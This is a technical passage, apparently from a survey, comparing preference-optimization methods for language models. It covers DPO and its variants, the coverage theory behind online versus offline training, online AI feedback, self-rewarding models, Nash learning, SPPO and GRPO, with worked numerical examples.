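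The direct version is closer to DPO, but its summaries kept getting longer as the loss fell, so the team used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint's summaries still averaged 41 words, compared with 24 for SFT.

### Does coverage explain why online methods can do better?

Raheja and Pochhi explain PPO's advantage with a coverage theorem that they attribute to Song and colleagues, who in fact proved something different. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, DPO needs data covering every policy, while PPO needs data covering only the best one. They argue that PPO can explore and find good answers missing from the data, while DPO gets no training signal from those answers, so they recommend PPO when preference data are limited.

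Song and colleagues assume that the data come from the reference model, and measure coverage by $C$, the largest factor by which any policy can raise the reference model's probability of an answer. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, DPO falls short of the best possible objective by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Because $C$ has to hold for every conceivable policy, it is at least $10^{470}$ when there are $10^{470}$ possible answers. This worst-case guarantee is therefore too loose to be useful in practice, and it doesn't measure how often DPO fails.

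For RLHF, $C$ has to hold only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model, but it must hold for all of them. The team conjectures that covering the best policy alone would not be enough.

In the theorem, RLHF has the better guarantee because its rewards are bounded and its KL penalty applies to the policy's own outputs. Together these limit how much the policy can raise an answer's probability, and DPO has no such limit. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF optimum can make an answer at most $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model does, so an answer that starts at one in a trillion stays below 0.05%. The advantage doesn't come from exploration, because RLHF trains its reward model on the same fixed pairs as DPO and never collects another judgment. PPO may produce an answer unlike any in the data, but the score it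 receives is only the reward model's estimate.

Training on some answers also changes the probabilities of answers missing from the data, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and drew training pairs from only 50 of the answers. Both DPO and RLHF made the best answer more likely, although it was not among the 50. When the team removed the shared features, DPO instead moved probability to unseen answers regardless of their quality. The danger is that the effect on unseen answers is uncontrolled.

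An offline method, which trains on a fixed dataset, can still have a guarantee that requires the data to cover only a single policy. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) obtained such a guarantee in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by changing one line of DPO to penalize large departures from the reference model more heavily.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested the coverage explanation. They trained 770-million-parameter models online and offline with the same loss, a relative of DPO's, and online training did better on all four datasets. They then saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the shuffled pairs. Coverage was now identical, but most of the gap remained on three of the datasets. On the fourth, Chat Arena, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close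 to matching online training. Light shuffling did little harm, which suggests that the data need to come from roughly the current policy.

Song and colleagues used their theory to design HyPO, a hybrid that adds only a KL penalty on fresh outputs to DPO. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut DPO's KL distance from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still trailed published PPO results, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Song and colleagues suspect that a separate reward model also generalizes better. Tang and colleagues found some support for this. Their separate preference models judged new outputs more accurately than policies of the same size did, though they had the advantage of seeing both answers at once.

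The advice to choose PPO when data are limited is therefore only partly right. PPO controls the policy better, but its reward model has the same gaps as the dataset, and filling them takes new preference judgments. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) doubts that any dataset fixed in advance can cover enough for the strongest models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO needs fewer samples when it keeps collecting pairs from its current policy. The exploration argument applies much better to methods that keep collecting preferences than to PPO with a frozen reward model.

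## What do the variants of direct preference optimization change?

Most variants of DPO replace one or two parts of its loss, such as the implicit rewards or the logistic curve.

The table shows the variants' losses in a common notation. The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected outputs, and $m = \hat r_w - \hat r_l$ is DPO's margin. For each output, $\ell$ is its log-probability under the policy, $n$ is its length in tokens, and $u$ is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

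| Part changed | Method | Loss for one pair, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ |
| Curve | IPO | $(m-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$ |
| Curve | GPO | $f(m)$, for a choice of $f$ |
| Margin | ODPO | $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$ |
| Length | Length-normalized DPO | $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w/n_w-\hat r_l/n_l)$ |
| Length | R-DPO | $-\log\sigma(m+\alpha(n_w-n_l))$ |
| Reference model | CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w-\beta\ell_l)-\ell_w$ |
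| Reference model, length | ORPO | $-\ell_w/n_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$, where $o$ is the log-odds of the average token |
| Reference model, length, margin | SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w/n_w-\beta\ell_l/n_l-\gamma)$ |
| Divergence | f-DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta f'(u_w)-\beta f'(u_l))$ |
| Divergence | χPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(u_w+\log u_w)-\beta(u_l+\log u_l))$ |
| Need for pairs | KTO | $1-\sigma(\hat r-z)$ for a good output, $1-\sigma(z-\hat r)$ for a bad one |

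### The loss curve

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic curve with a parabola that reaches zero at a margin of 0.5. The pair worked through for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 and −3, has exactly that margin, so IPO would leave it unchanged, while DPO's next training step would widen it. At a margin of 2, DPO would still widen the margin, but IPO would narrow it.

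*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives IPO from its ΨPO objective, which applies an adjustable function $\Psi$ to the probability of winning a comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, which goes to infinity as $q$ approaches 1, so DPO has no best margin for a pair that always gets the same label.

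IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so an answer's reward is its average win rate, which cannot exceed 1. Suppose a prompt has two answers, one of which is always preferred, and the reference model picks each half the time. IPO's best policy picks the preferred answer with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. This probability is 51% when $\beta$ is 10, 62% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 0.1, while DPO moves toward 100% at all three values. If judges prefer the winner only 80% of the time and the data include both outcomes, IPO settles at a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Winata and colleagues point out that IPO's derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model.

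The evidence in the IPO paper comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers, where DPO ignored the reference model and IPO did not. The paper also reports a result that is hard to explain. DPO ranked an answer that beat all three rivals 75% of the time below an answer that beat one rival 99% of the time and lost to two others. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks answers by their total wins, which favors the answer that beat all three. Something other than the DPO loss must have caused this result, perhaps uneven sampling or incomplete training.

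IPO's fix for "overfitting" is also narrower than that term might suggest. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two outputs' probabilities but not how far each probability changes, so it allows likelihood displacement as DPO does.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the curve as a free choice. Besides the curves of DPO, SLiC-HF and IPO, their GPO family includes others from older work on classification. Logistic and exponential curves push forever, ever more weakly. A hinge stops at a target, and a parabola pulls back beyond it. (The paper also lists the "Savage" curve, which isn't convex although the family is supposed to be. It pushes only weakly on badly misordered pairs, which makes it tolerant of wrong labels.)

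Close to the reference model, every smooth loss curve is approximately a parabola, so the choice of curve only rescales $\beta$. By the team's formula, DPO needs twice IPO's $\beta$ to keep the model equally close to the reference. They write IPO's loss as $(m-1)^2$, so using a $\beta$ from their paper in the table's version would halve IPO's target gap between log-ratios.

Their experiments on summarization, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, support this view. The choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of curve. Every curve reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL distance, but the parabola did best with $\beta$ near 1 and most others with $\beta$ near 10. In a second test, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the variants again performed about equally.

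### The margin

DPO treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use ratings to tell them apart. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the margin:

$$\Delta = \alpha\, g\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function, usually the logarithm in their experiments. With $\alpha = 1$ and a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and a six-point difference gives 1.8. On the pair with a margin of 0.5, the larger offset raises the weight of the push from 0.38 to 0.78.

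When two responses' scores differ by less than 1, the logarithm is negative, so ODPO requires a smaller margin between them than DPO does. This happened often in the sentiment experiment, where two film reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5 and so had an offset of −0.7 or lower. Part of ODPO's benefit there may have come from giving less weight to close pairs, rather than from requiring a larger margin for clear ones.

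ODPO's gains over DPO were largest with little data. In a test of reducing toxic output, DPO barely helped with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two were closer. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred ODPO to DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Because the test used only 100 posts, most of these results are indistinguishable from a tie.

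*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same loss as ODPO in a different way. It adds a bonus for an output's rating to the reward in the RLHF objective, then repeats the DPO derivation. The resulting method, RDPO, is ODPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap, and one setting controls how much to rely on the ratings.

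Their main addition is a theoretical guarantee for RDPO. The known error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, but RDPO's bound avoids this growth when the ratings are accurate. If one answer wins nearly every comparison with another, more votes add little information about how much better it is, whereas the gap between their ratings measures this directly.

A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to the DPO loss:

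$$-\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - m)^2}{2V}$$

Here $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the rating gap and $V$ is the assumed variance of its errors. If the gap is 0.5 and $V$ is 1, the ML-RDPO loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.81. For a pair that always gets the same label, no finite margin minimizes the RDPO loss. ML-RDPO can also combine votes and ratings that people gave to different outputs.

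RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ML-RDPO had the second highest. Both beat DPO, IPO and SimPO, which had no access to the ratings, and several methods that did, including MaPPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes MaPPO, which uses prior reward scores to reduce the penalty on the rejected output. In one of Lan's examples, the two outputs score 0.95 and 0.91, so penalizing the second would suppress a good answer.

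### Length

Dividing log-probability by length can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a 40-token chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and an 80-token rejected answer has −72. The chosen answer's total is higher by 32, but its average per token is lower, at −1.0 against −0.9. Training on totals therefore has little left to correct in this pair, while training on averages still has to reverse the order.

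DPO's log-ratios are sums over tokens, so they depend on length. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the log-ratio of a 40-token answer rises by 2 and that of an 80-token answer by 4. When the chosen answer is the longer one, a small change in each token's log-probability can widen the margin a lot. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so both rise by 0.05. This also shrinks the margins, so $\beta$ has to be much larger.

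In *RainbowPO*, a study of DPO's variants, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length normalization. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. The models were then tested on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Length normalization raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and made answers about 10% shorter.

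R-DPO, from Park and colleagues (2024), instead penalizes the policy by $\alpha$ for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty adds $\alpha(n_w - n_l)$ to the margin. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and answers of 40 and 80 tokens, the pair's weight at the first training step is 0.60 if judges chose the short answer and 0.40 if they chose the long one. The sign is easy to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues write R-DPO's implicit reward with the length penalty subtracted, and putting that expression directly into the DPO loss would give more weight to pairs in which judges chose the long answer.

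### The reference model

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO; Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference model, as SLiC-HF had, because DPO has to store and run two models. CPO assumes a uniform reference model, which gives every output the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. It also adds SFT on the chosen output.

Removing the reference model saves little in offline training, because the model never changes and developers can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload it. Assuming a uniform reference also changes the objective, since a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution encourages variety but doesn't preserve what the policy learned in SFT.

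SimPO also drops the reference model, but it compares average log-probabilities per token and requires a fixed margin $\gamma$. On the 40-token and 80-token answers, CPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has a margin of 3.2, so the gradient of its preference term has a weight of only 0.04. SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ has a margin of −0.7 and a weight of 0.67.

ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage. It converts each output's average log-probability per token into a probability $p$, then compares the odds, $p/(1-p)$. For the same two answers, $p$ is 0.37 and 0.41, so the odds are 0.58 and 0.69. Zhao and colleagues show that this comparison is close to SimPO's with the fixed margin removed and a $\beta$ that rises with the rejected answer's probability. In this example, $\beta$ would be about 1.7.

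One argument for dropping the reference model is that the policy inherits its mistakes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss while still ranking a pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, zero loss means that tuning has multiplied the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 150. If the reference model made the rejected output 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the tuned policy still makes it about 20 times as likely.

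Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, argue that, in principle, the best policy should depend on people's preferences, not on the reference model or the shape of the loss function. Their method gives the policy the other output as context when it scores each output in a pair. However, their proof of independence applies to an objective without a KL penalty, while the loss they train on still includes the reference model.

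The experiments on translation seem to favor CPO. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 pairs. On translation out of English, CPO raised the average score given by an automatic quality model from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1. That quality model had helped choose the training pairs, but human raters also scored CPO's translations higher than the original model's, at 5.16 versus 4.86 out of 6. However, CPO differs from DPO in two ways, and one of them, the SFT term, also helps DPO. Xu and colleagues found that adding the term to DPO improved it significantly, and that CPO did worse without it.

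Results on chat models are also mixed. Zhao and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates of 48.0% for SimPO, 38.0% for DPO, 31.9% for CPO and 22.9% for ORPO after one pass through the data. ORPO did no better than the untuned model, but starting from a finished chat model gave it little chance to show the benefit of merging the two stages. SimPO, CPO and ORPO all work without a reference model, so the lack of one can't explain SimPO's high win rate.

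Zhao and colleagues suggest that SimPO implicitly uses a reference model. Subtracting $\gamma$ is equivalent to using an imaginary reference that favors the chosen output by $\gamma/\beta$ per token on every pair. They therefore blended this imaginary reference with the real one, and found a blend that beat either alone. Its advantage over a well-tuned SimPO is uncertain. With an adjusted learning-rate warm-up, the blend scored 48.5% against SimPO's 48.4% after three passes, though a second judge, Llama 3 70B, gave the blend 63.4% and SimPO 60.9%. The imaginary reference depends on the labels, so it is not a model that the policy could stay close to.

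A high win rate therefore doesn't require a reference model, though it may require some other restraint, such as CPO's SFT term or a short training run. SimPO gained only 0.4 points from two more passes and further tuning, while DPO gained 5.7.

### The divergence

The logarithm in DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* introduced f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other $f$-divergences. Each $f$-divergence measures the difference between two distributions using a convex function $f$. When the DPO derivation still holds, $\log u$ becomes $f'(u)$, the derivative of $f$.

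Taking the KL divergence in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy, gives $f'(u) = -1/u$. In the first worked pair, $u$ is 7.4 for the chosen output and 0.05 for the rejected one. DPO's margin is 0.5, but the new margin is 2.0, nearly all of it from the rejected output. The loss becomes small sooner when the policy gives a rejected output almost no probability, which discourages the policy from doing this to many outputs.

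χPO, from Huang, Zhan and Xie, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and $\log u$ becomes $u + \log u$. The extra term hardly matters for small $u$ but dominates for large $u$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected output's probability doesn't change. To predict a 95% preference, χPO needs the chosen output to become only about 27 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with DPO's 6 trillion. This is how χPO keeps the policy from betting heavily on outputs that the data barely cover, although it does little to stop a rejected output's probability from collapsing. (The full method also caps the margin.)

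A later method with a similar name, *f-PO*, minimizes one of these divergences between the policy and the ideal policy, instead of changing the penalty for leaving the reference model.

### The need for pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, replaces the second output with a baseline $z$. This baseline estimates the average implicit reward of the policy's own outputs, which equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Training pushes the implicit rewards of good outputs above $z$ and those of bad outputs below it. If $z$ is 0.1, a good output with an implicit reward of 0.2 has a loss of 0.48, and a bad one with an implicit reward of −0.3 has a loss of 0.40. The two outputs can come from different prompts. Good and bad outputs have separate weights to compensate when users give many more of one verdict than the other.

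*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as maximizing how useful outputs are to people, as modeled by prospect theory, instead of the likelihood of their choices. In practice, this mainly changes how much each example affects training. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO's value curve flattens at both ends, so it gives little weight to outputs whose implicit reward is far from the baseline. A good output 5 below the baseline gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. This protects the policy from mislabeled outputs, but the policy may also fail to learn good outputs that are difficult.

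*Relative Preference Optimization* loosens the requirement differently, by also comparing outputs written for different prompts. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* splits the DPO loss into parts and finds that DPO fails to determine each output's own probability because its regularizer is oversimplified. Restoring the full regularizer fixes this, and the rewritten loss accepts other kinds of feedback as well as pairs.

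### Testing the components together

Zhao and colleagues sorted the changes into seven components and added each to DPO separately. DPO alone had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%. Length normalization raised it to 44.3%, and selecting the training data with RSO raised it to 42.9%. IPO's curve lowered it to 39.5%, and a fixed margin left it almost unchanged at 41.7%. The blended reference model gave 40.2%, and Mallows-DPO's scaling by disagreement gave 41.1%. Zhao and colleagues say that these last two help even on their own, but they do so only when the Llama judge's results are averaged in, and the average gains are 0.04 and 0.16 points.

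The results differed when the team started from length-normalized DPO, which scored 44.3%. The blended reference now added 3.2 points and the scaling added 1.7, while RSO lowered the score by 1.1 points and a fixed margin lowered it by 1.5. Adding SFT on the chosen output lowered it by 4.4 points, although it had helped in translation. The chosen answers here came from the model itself, so it may have had little to learn from imitating them, whereas many of the chosen translations came from GPT-4.

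RainbowPO, which combines length normalization, the blended reference and the scaling, reached 51.7%. Removing length normalization lowered this to 45.7%, removing the scaling to 48.5%, and removing the blended reference to 50.5%. Under the Llama judge, RainbowPO scored slightly higher without the blended reference (64.6%) than with it (63.9%).

Length normalization has the best support, since it helped on its own and removing it hurt most, according to both judges. The benefits of the other changes are less certain. The team tested one model on one benchmark, and tuned settings on that same benchmark. The reported standard errors of about 0.8 points don't account for differences between training runs. Adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which doesn't alter the loss, added 1.1 points, about as much as RainbowPO lost without its blended reference.

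## What do online, iterative and self-play methods add?

DPO can train on a dataset collected months earlier. Online methods are slower and need a judge available during training, but the judge evaluates the current model's outputs.

### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

Suppose a dataset has many pairs in which the rejected answer invents a citation. The policy soon stops inventing citations and then learns little more from those pairs. Meanwhile, it may have started opening every answer with a long apology. If no pair contains such an apology, the data doesn't directly discourage it.

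*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two mismatches between the dataset's answers and the policy's own. The first exists before training if a different model wrote the dataset's answers, and SFT on those answers reduces it. The second grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point, so nothing done before training can remove it. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, offline DPO improved until about step 3,500 and then got sharply worse, while DPO with fresh pairs kept improving.

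### Online AI feedback

Online AI feedback (OAIF) repeats three steps. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a separate language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. The update treats the answers and the choice between them as fixed data, so it is an ordinary DPO update. The reference model is the SFT model throughout. The IPO or SLiC loss can be used in place of the DPO loss.

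The team trained a small PaLM 2 model with a large PaLM 2 model as the judge, which saw each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. Human raters then compared the results with offline DPO:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

These differences are large, but fresher data may not explain all of them. The offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from PaLM 2's, so the runs differ in the source of the labels as well as the age of the data.

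An AI judge is also easy to redirect. When the team told it to prefer shorter answers, the policy's answers shrank from about 120 tokens to 40 on average, and they were still better than the SFT model's. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking an AI judge only to choose between answers wastes information. He, Zhao and colleagues instead ask it for scores, which they use to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own answers. They report that the scores agree with people more often than AI choices do, and that the method outperforms OAIF.

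### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO, which generates a new batch of answers for each round, can keep the SFT model as its reference or switch to the latest policy. This choice changes what the KL penalty means. If every round starts from the last policy as its reference, uses the same reward $r$ and reaches its optimum, then after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

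Three rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a third of the $\beta$. For example, if two answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the starting model generates them equally often, and $\beta$ is 1, the better answer's probability relative to the other rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. If the SFT model remained the reference in every round, the probability would stay at 73%.

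Early iterative DPO used a fixed reward model as the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy itself as the judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example evaluations. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and gave each one three scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. Each round of DPO started from the previous round's model, which would also be the reference model in the usual DPO setup.

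On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after SFT, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. These rates are not adjusted for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so part of the gain may come from the AI judge's bias toward long answers. The process also relied on a fixed Llama 2 chat model to generate new prompts, so it was not fully self-contained.

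Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. A simplified model helps to explain why. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a policy whose reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer, with the current policy as the reference in each round. Substituting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

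With $\beta = 1$, training turns a 60–40 split between two answers into 69–31, making the likelier answer even more likely whether or not it is right. Yuan and colleagues' model wrote out evaluations instead of using its own log-probabilities, so it could catch some errors, but it had no outside source of correct answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematical performance by having the model judge individual reasoning steps.

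Generating answers takes much of the time in online training. OPTune saves some of it by regenerating answers only for the prompts whose existing answers score lowest, and reusing existing answers for the rest. It also gives pairs with a larger reward gap more weight in the DPO loss. The reused answers contribute somewhat stale pairs. A low score may also mean that a prompt is impossible to answer well, in which case regenerating gains little. This selection works with either choice of reference model.

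### Preferences that run in a circle

All the methods above except IPO assume that a score can rank the outputs. No score can do this if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Such a cycle can arise without any individual judge being inconsistent. For example, if 20% of judges hold each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the other 40% toss a coin, each of the three preferences gets 60%.

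No set of scores fits these preferences. A Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ between A and B, and the same between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 0.81, which predicts that judges prefer A to C 69% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time. If judges compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

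The fit can be worse when the data are uneven. If the dataset has no pairs comparing C with A, A gets the highest score. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that picks each of the three answers equally often, the best policy answers A 98% of the time. A policy that always answers C would beat it in about 60% of comparisons.

An even mixture of the three answers has no such weakness. Against it, A meets itself a third of the time and ties, beats B 60% of the time and beats C 40% of the time:

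$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5$$

The same holds for B and C, so no other policy beats the mixture on average. Any answer a user receives still has a rival that 60% of judges would prefer.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, make this kind of policy the goal of training:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

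Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers an output of $\pi$ to one of $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner. The method trains a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two outputs together and predicts which one a judge would choose, so it can represent a cycle of preferences.

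The full objective adds a KL penalty for each player, with the SFT model as the reference. The team's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of the current policy and the reference model, formed by raising each model's probabilities to a power, multiplying them together and rescaling the result. Training against this blend keeps the policy from cycling. The team proved that in a simplified setting the latest policy converges to the equilibrium, whereas many older algorithms guarantee this only for an average of all past policies. Storing and sampling from all of them would be impractical with large language models.

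In a summarization experiment judged by PaLM 2, the version with a weight of 0.125 on the reference model beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and pure self-play 59.2% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the fixed SFT model won 14.8% of comparisons with the RLHF policy, so training against a moving opponent mattered. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because the two methods used different judges in training and the team did not tune either thoroughly.

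Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash learning represents diverse preferences better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle. The policy that maximizes reward always picks the same answer, while the Nash equilibrium picks each answer about a third of the time. But that reward-maximizing policy has no KL penalty. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model would give the favored answer about 44% of the time. Nash learning also doesn't represent an ordinary minority. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to always answer A.

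### Self-play preference optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the same kind of equilibrium with a simple regression loss. Their method, SPPO, begins with a classic rule for learning in games, which makes each answer more likely according to how often it beats the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$$

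The number $\eta$ sets the step size. Taking logarithms gives a target for each answer's log-ratio, apart from a normalizing term that is hard to compute. SPPO replaces that term with $\eta/2$ and minimizes the squared distance from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

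The square applies to the whole difference, though the preprint of the survey by Winata and colleagues misplaces it. The reference model is the previous round's policy. An answer that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same.

In the cycle, this update leaves an even mixture unchanged. If the policy instead picks A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the win rates are 50% for A, 47.5% for B and 52.5% for C. With $\eta = 1$, the ideal update raises C's share to 25.6% and lowers B's to 24.4%. As C's share grows, B wins more often, and the shares keep cycling. Wu and colleagues' convergence proof therefore covers the average of the policies from all rounds, although developers would normally use the last policy.

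SPPO also gives every output its own target. A winner that becomes less likely moves away from its target, so the loss discourages the likelihood displacement that DPO and IPO allow.

In the experiments, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and the team trained on the best and the worst. Each of three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, starting from a Mistral 7B chat model at 17.1%:

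| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |

SPPO was the only method to improve in every round. But another developer's iterative DPO model, built from the same starting model with the same judge, reached 26.4%, so SPPO's lead over a good DPO run is closer to 2 points than to 6. SPPO also kept its score on grade-school math (41.9% before training, 42.7% after), while iterative DPO fell to 32.3%.

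That lead may not come from game theory. The experiments used $\eta = 1{,}000$, which gives an answer that always beats the other four a target log-ratio of 400, far beyond what a short training run is likely to reach. When the log-ratio is still far from its target, the loss pushes each answer roughly in proportion to its win rate minus one half, much like REINFORCE with a baseline of one half. Estimating win rates from two answers instead of five also barely changed the final result (28.3% against 28.5%). The experiments didn't test whether PairRM's preferences contained cycles that SPPO handled better. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the targets according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

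### Online IPO is self-play

IPO was designed for fixed data and Nash learning for a moving opponent, but they meet when IPO goes online. Offline IPO rewards an answer for its average win rate against the outputs in the dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, replaced those outputs with samples from the current policy. Training can then settle only where

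$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi \mid x)/\beta}$$

Because the policy appears on both sides, it is the best reply to itself and therefore the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalized game. They also proved that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as the update from self-play, the version of Nash-MD whose opponent is the current policy. Their IPO-MD algorithm instead samples from Nash-MD's blend of the policy and the reference.

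Online DPO and online IPO converge to different policies. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, 60% of judges prefer A, the reference model picks each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Online DPO converges to a policy that picks A 98% of the time, and online IPO to one that picks A 73% of the time. With only two answers, the methods converge to the same policy only when judges split evenly.

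*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that online IPO's latest policy converges with high probability, but its analysis also suggests that the method may be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which adds a further restraint on how far the policy moves between stages.

### GRPO as a contrastive loss

GRPO looks unlike DPO because it uses rewards and reinforcement learning, but with two answers per prompt the updates are nearly the same. Subtracting the average of two unequal rewards and dividing by their standard deviation always gives +1 and −1. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, GRPO then moves the policy in the direction

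$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

up to a constant. DPO's update has the same direction, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the policy's implicit rewards come to agree with the judge.

Larger groups work similarly when a program marks answers right or wrong. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the GRPO update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. The factor is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.3 when nine in ten are.

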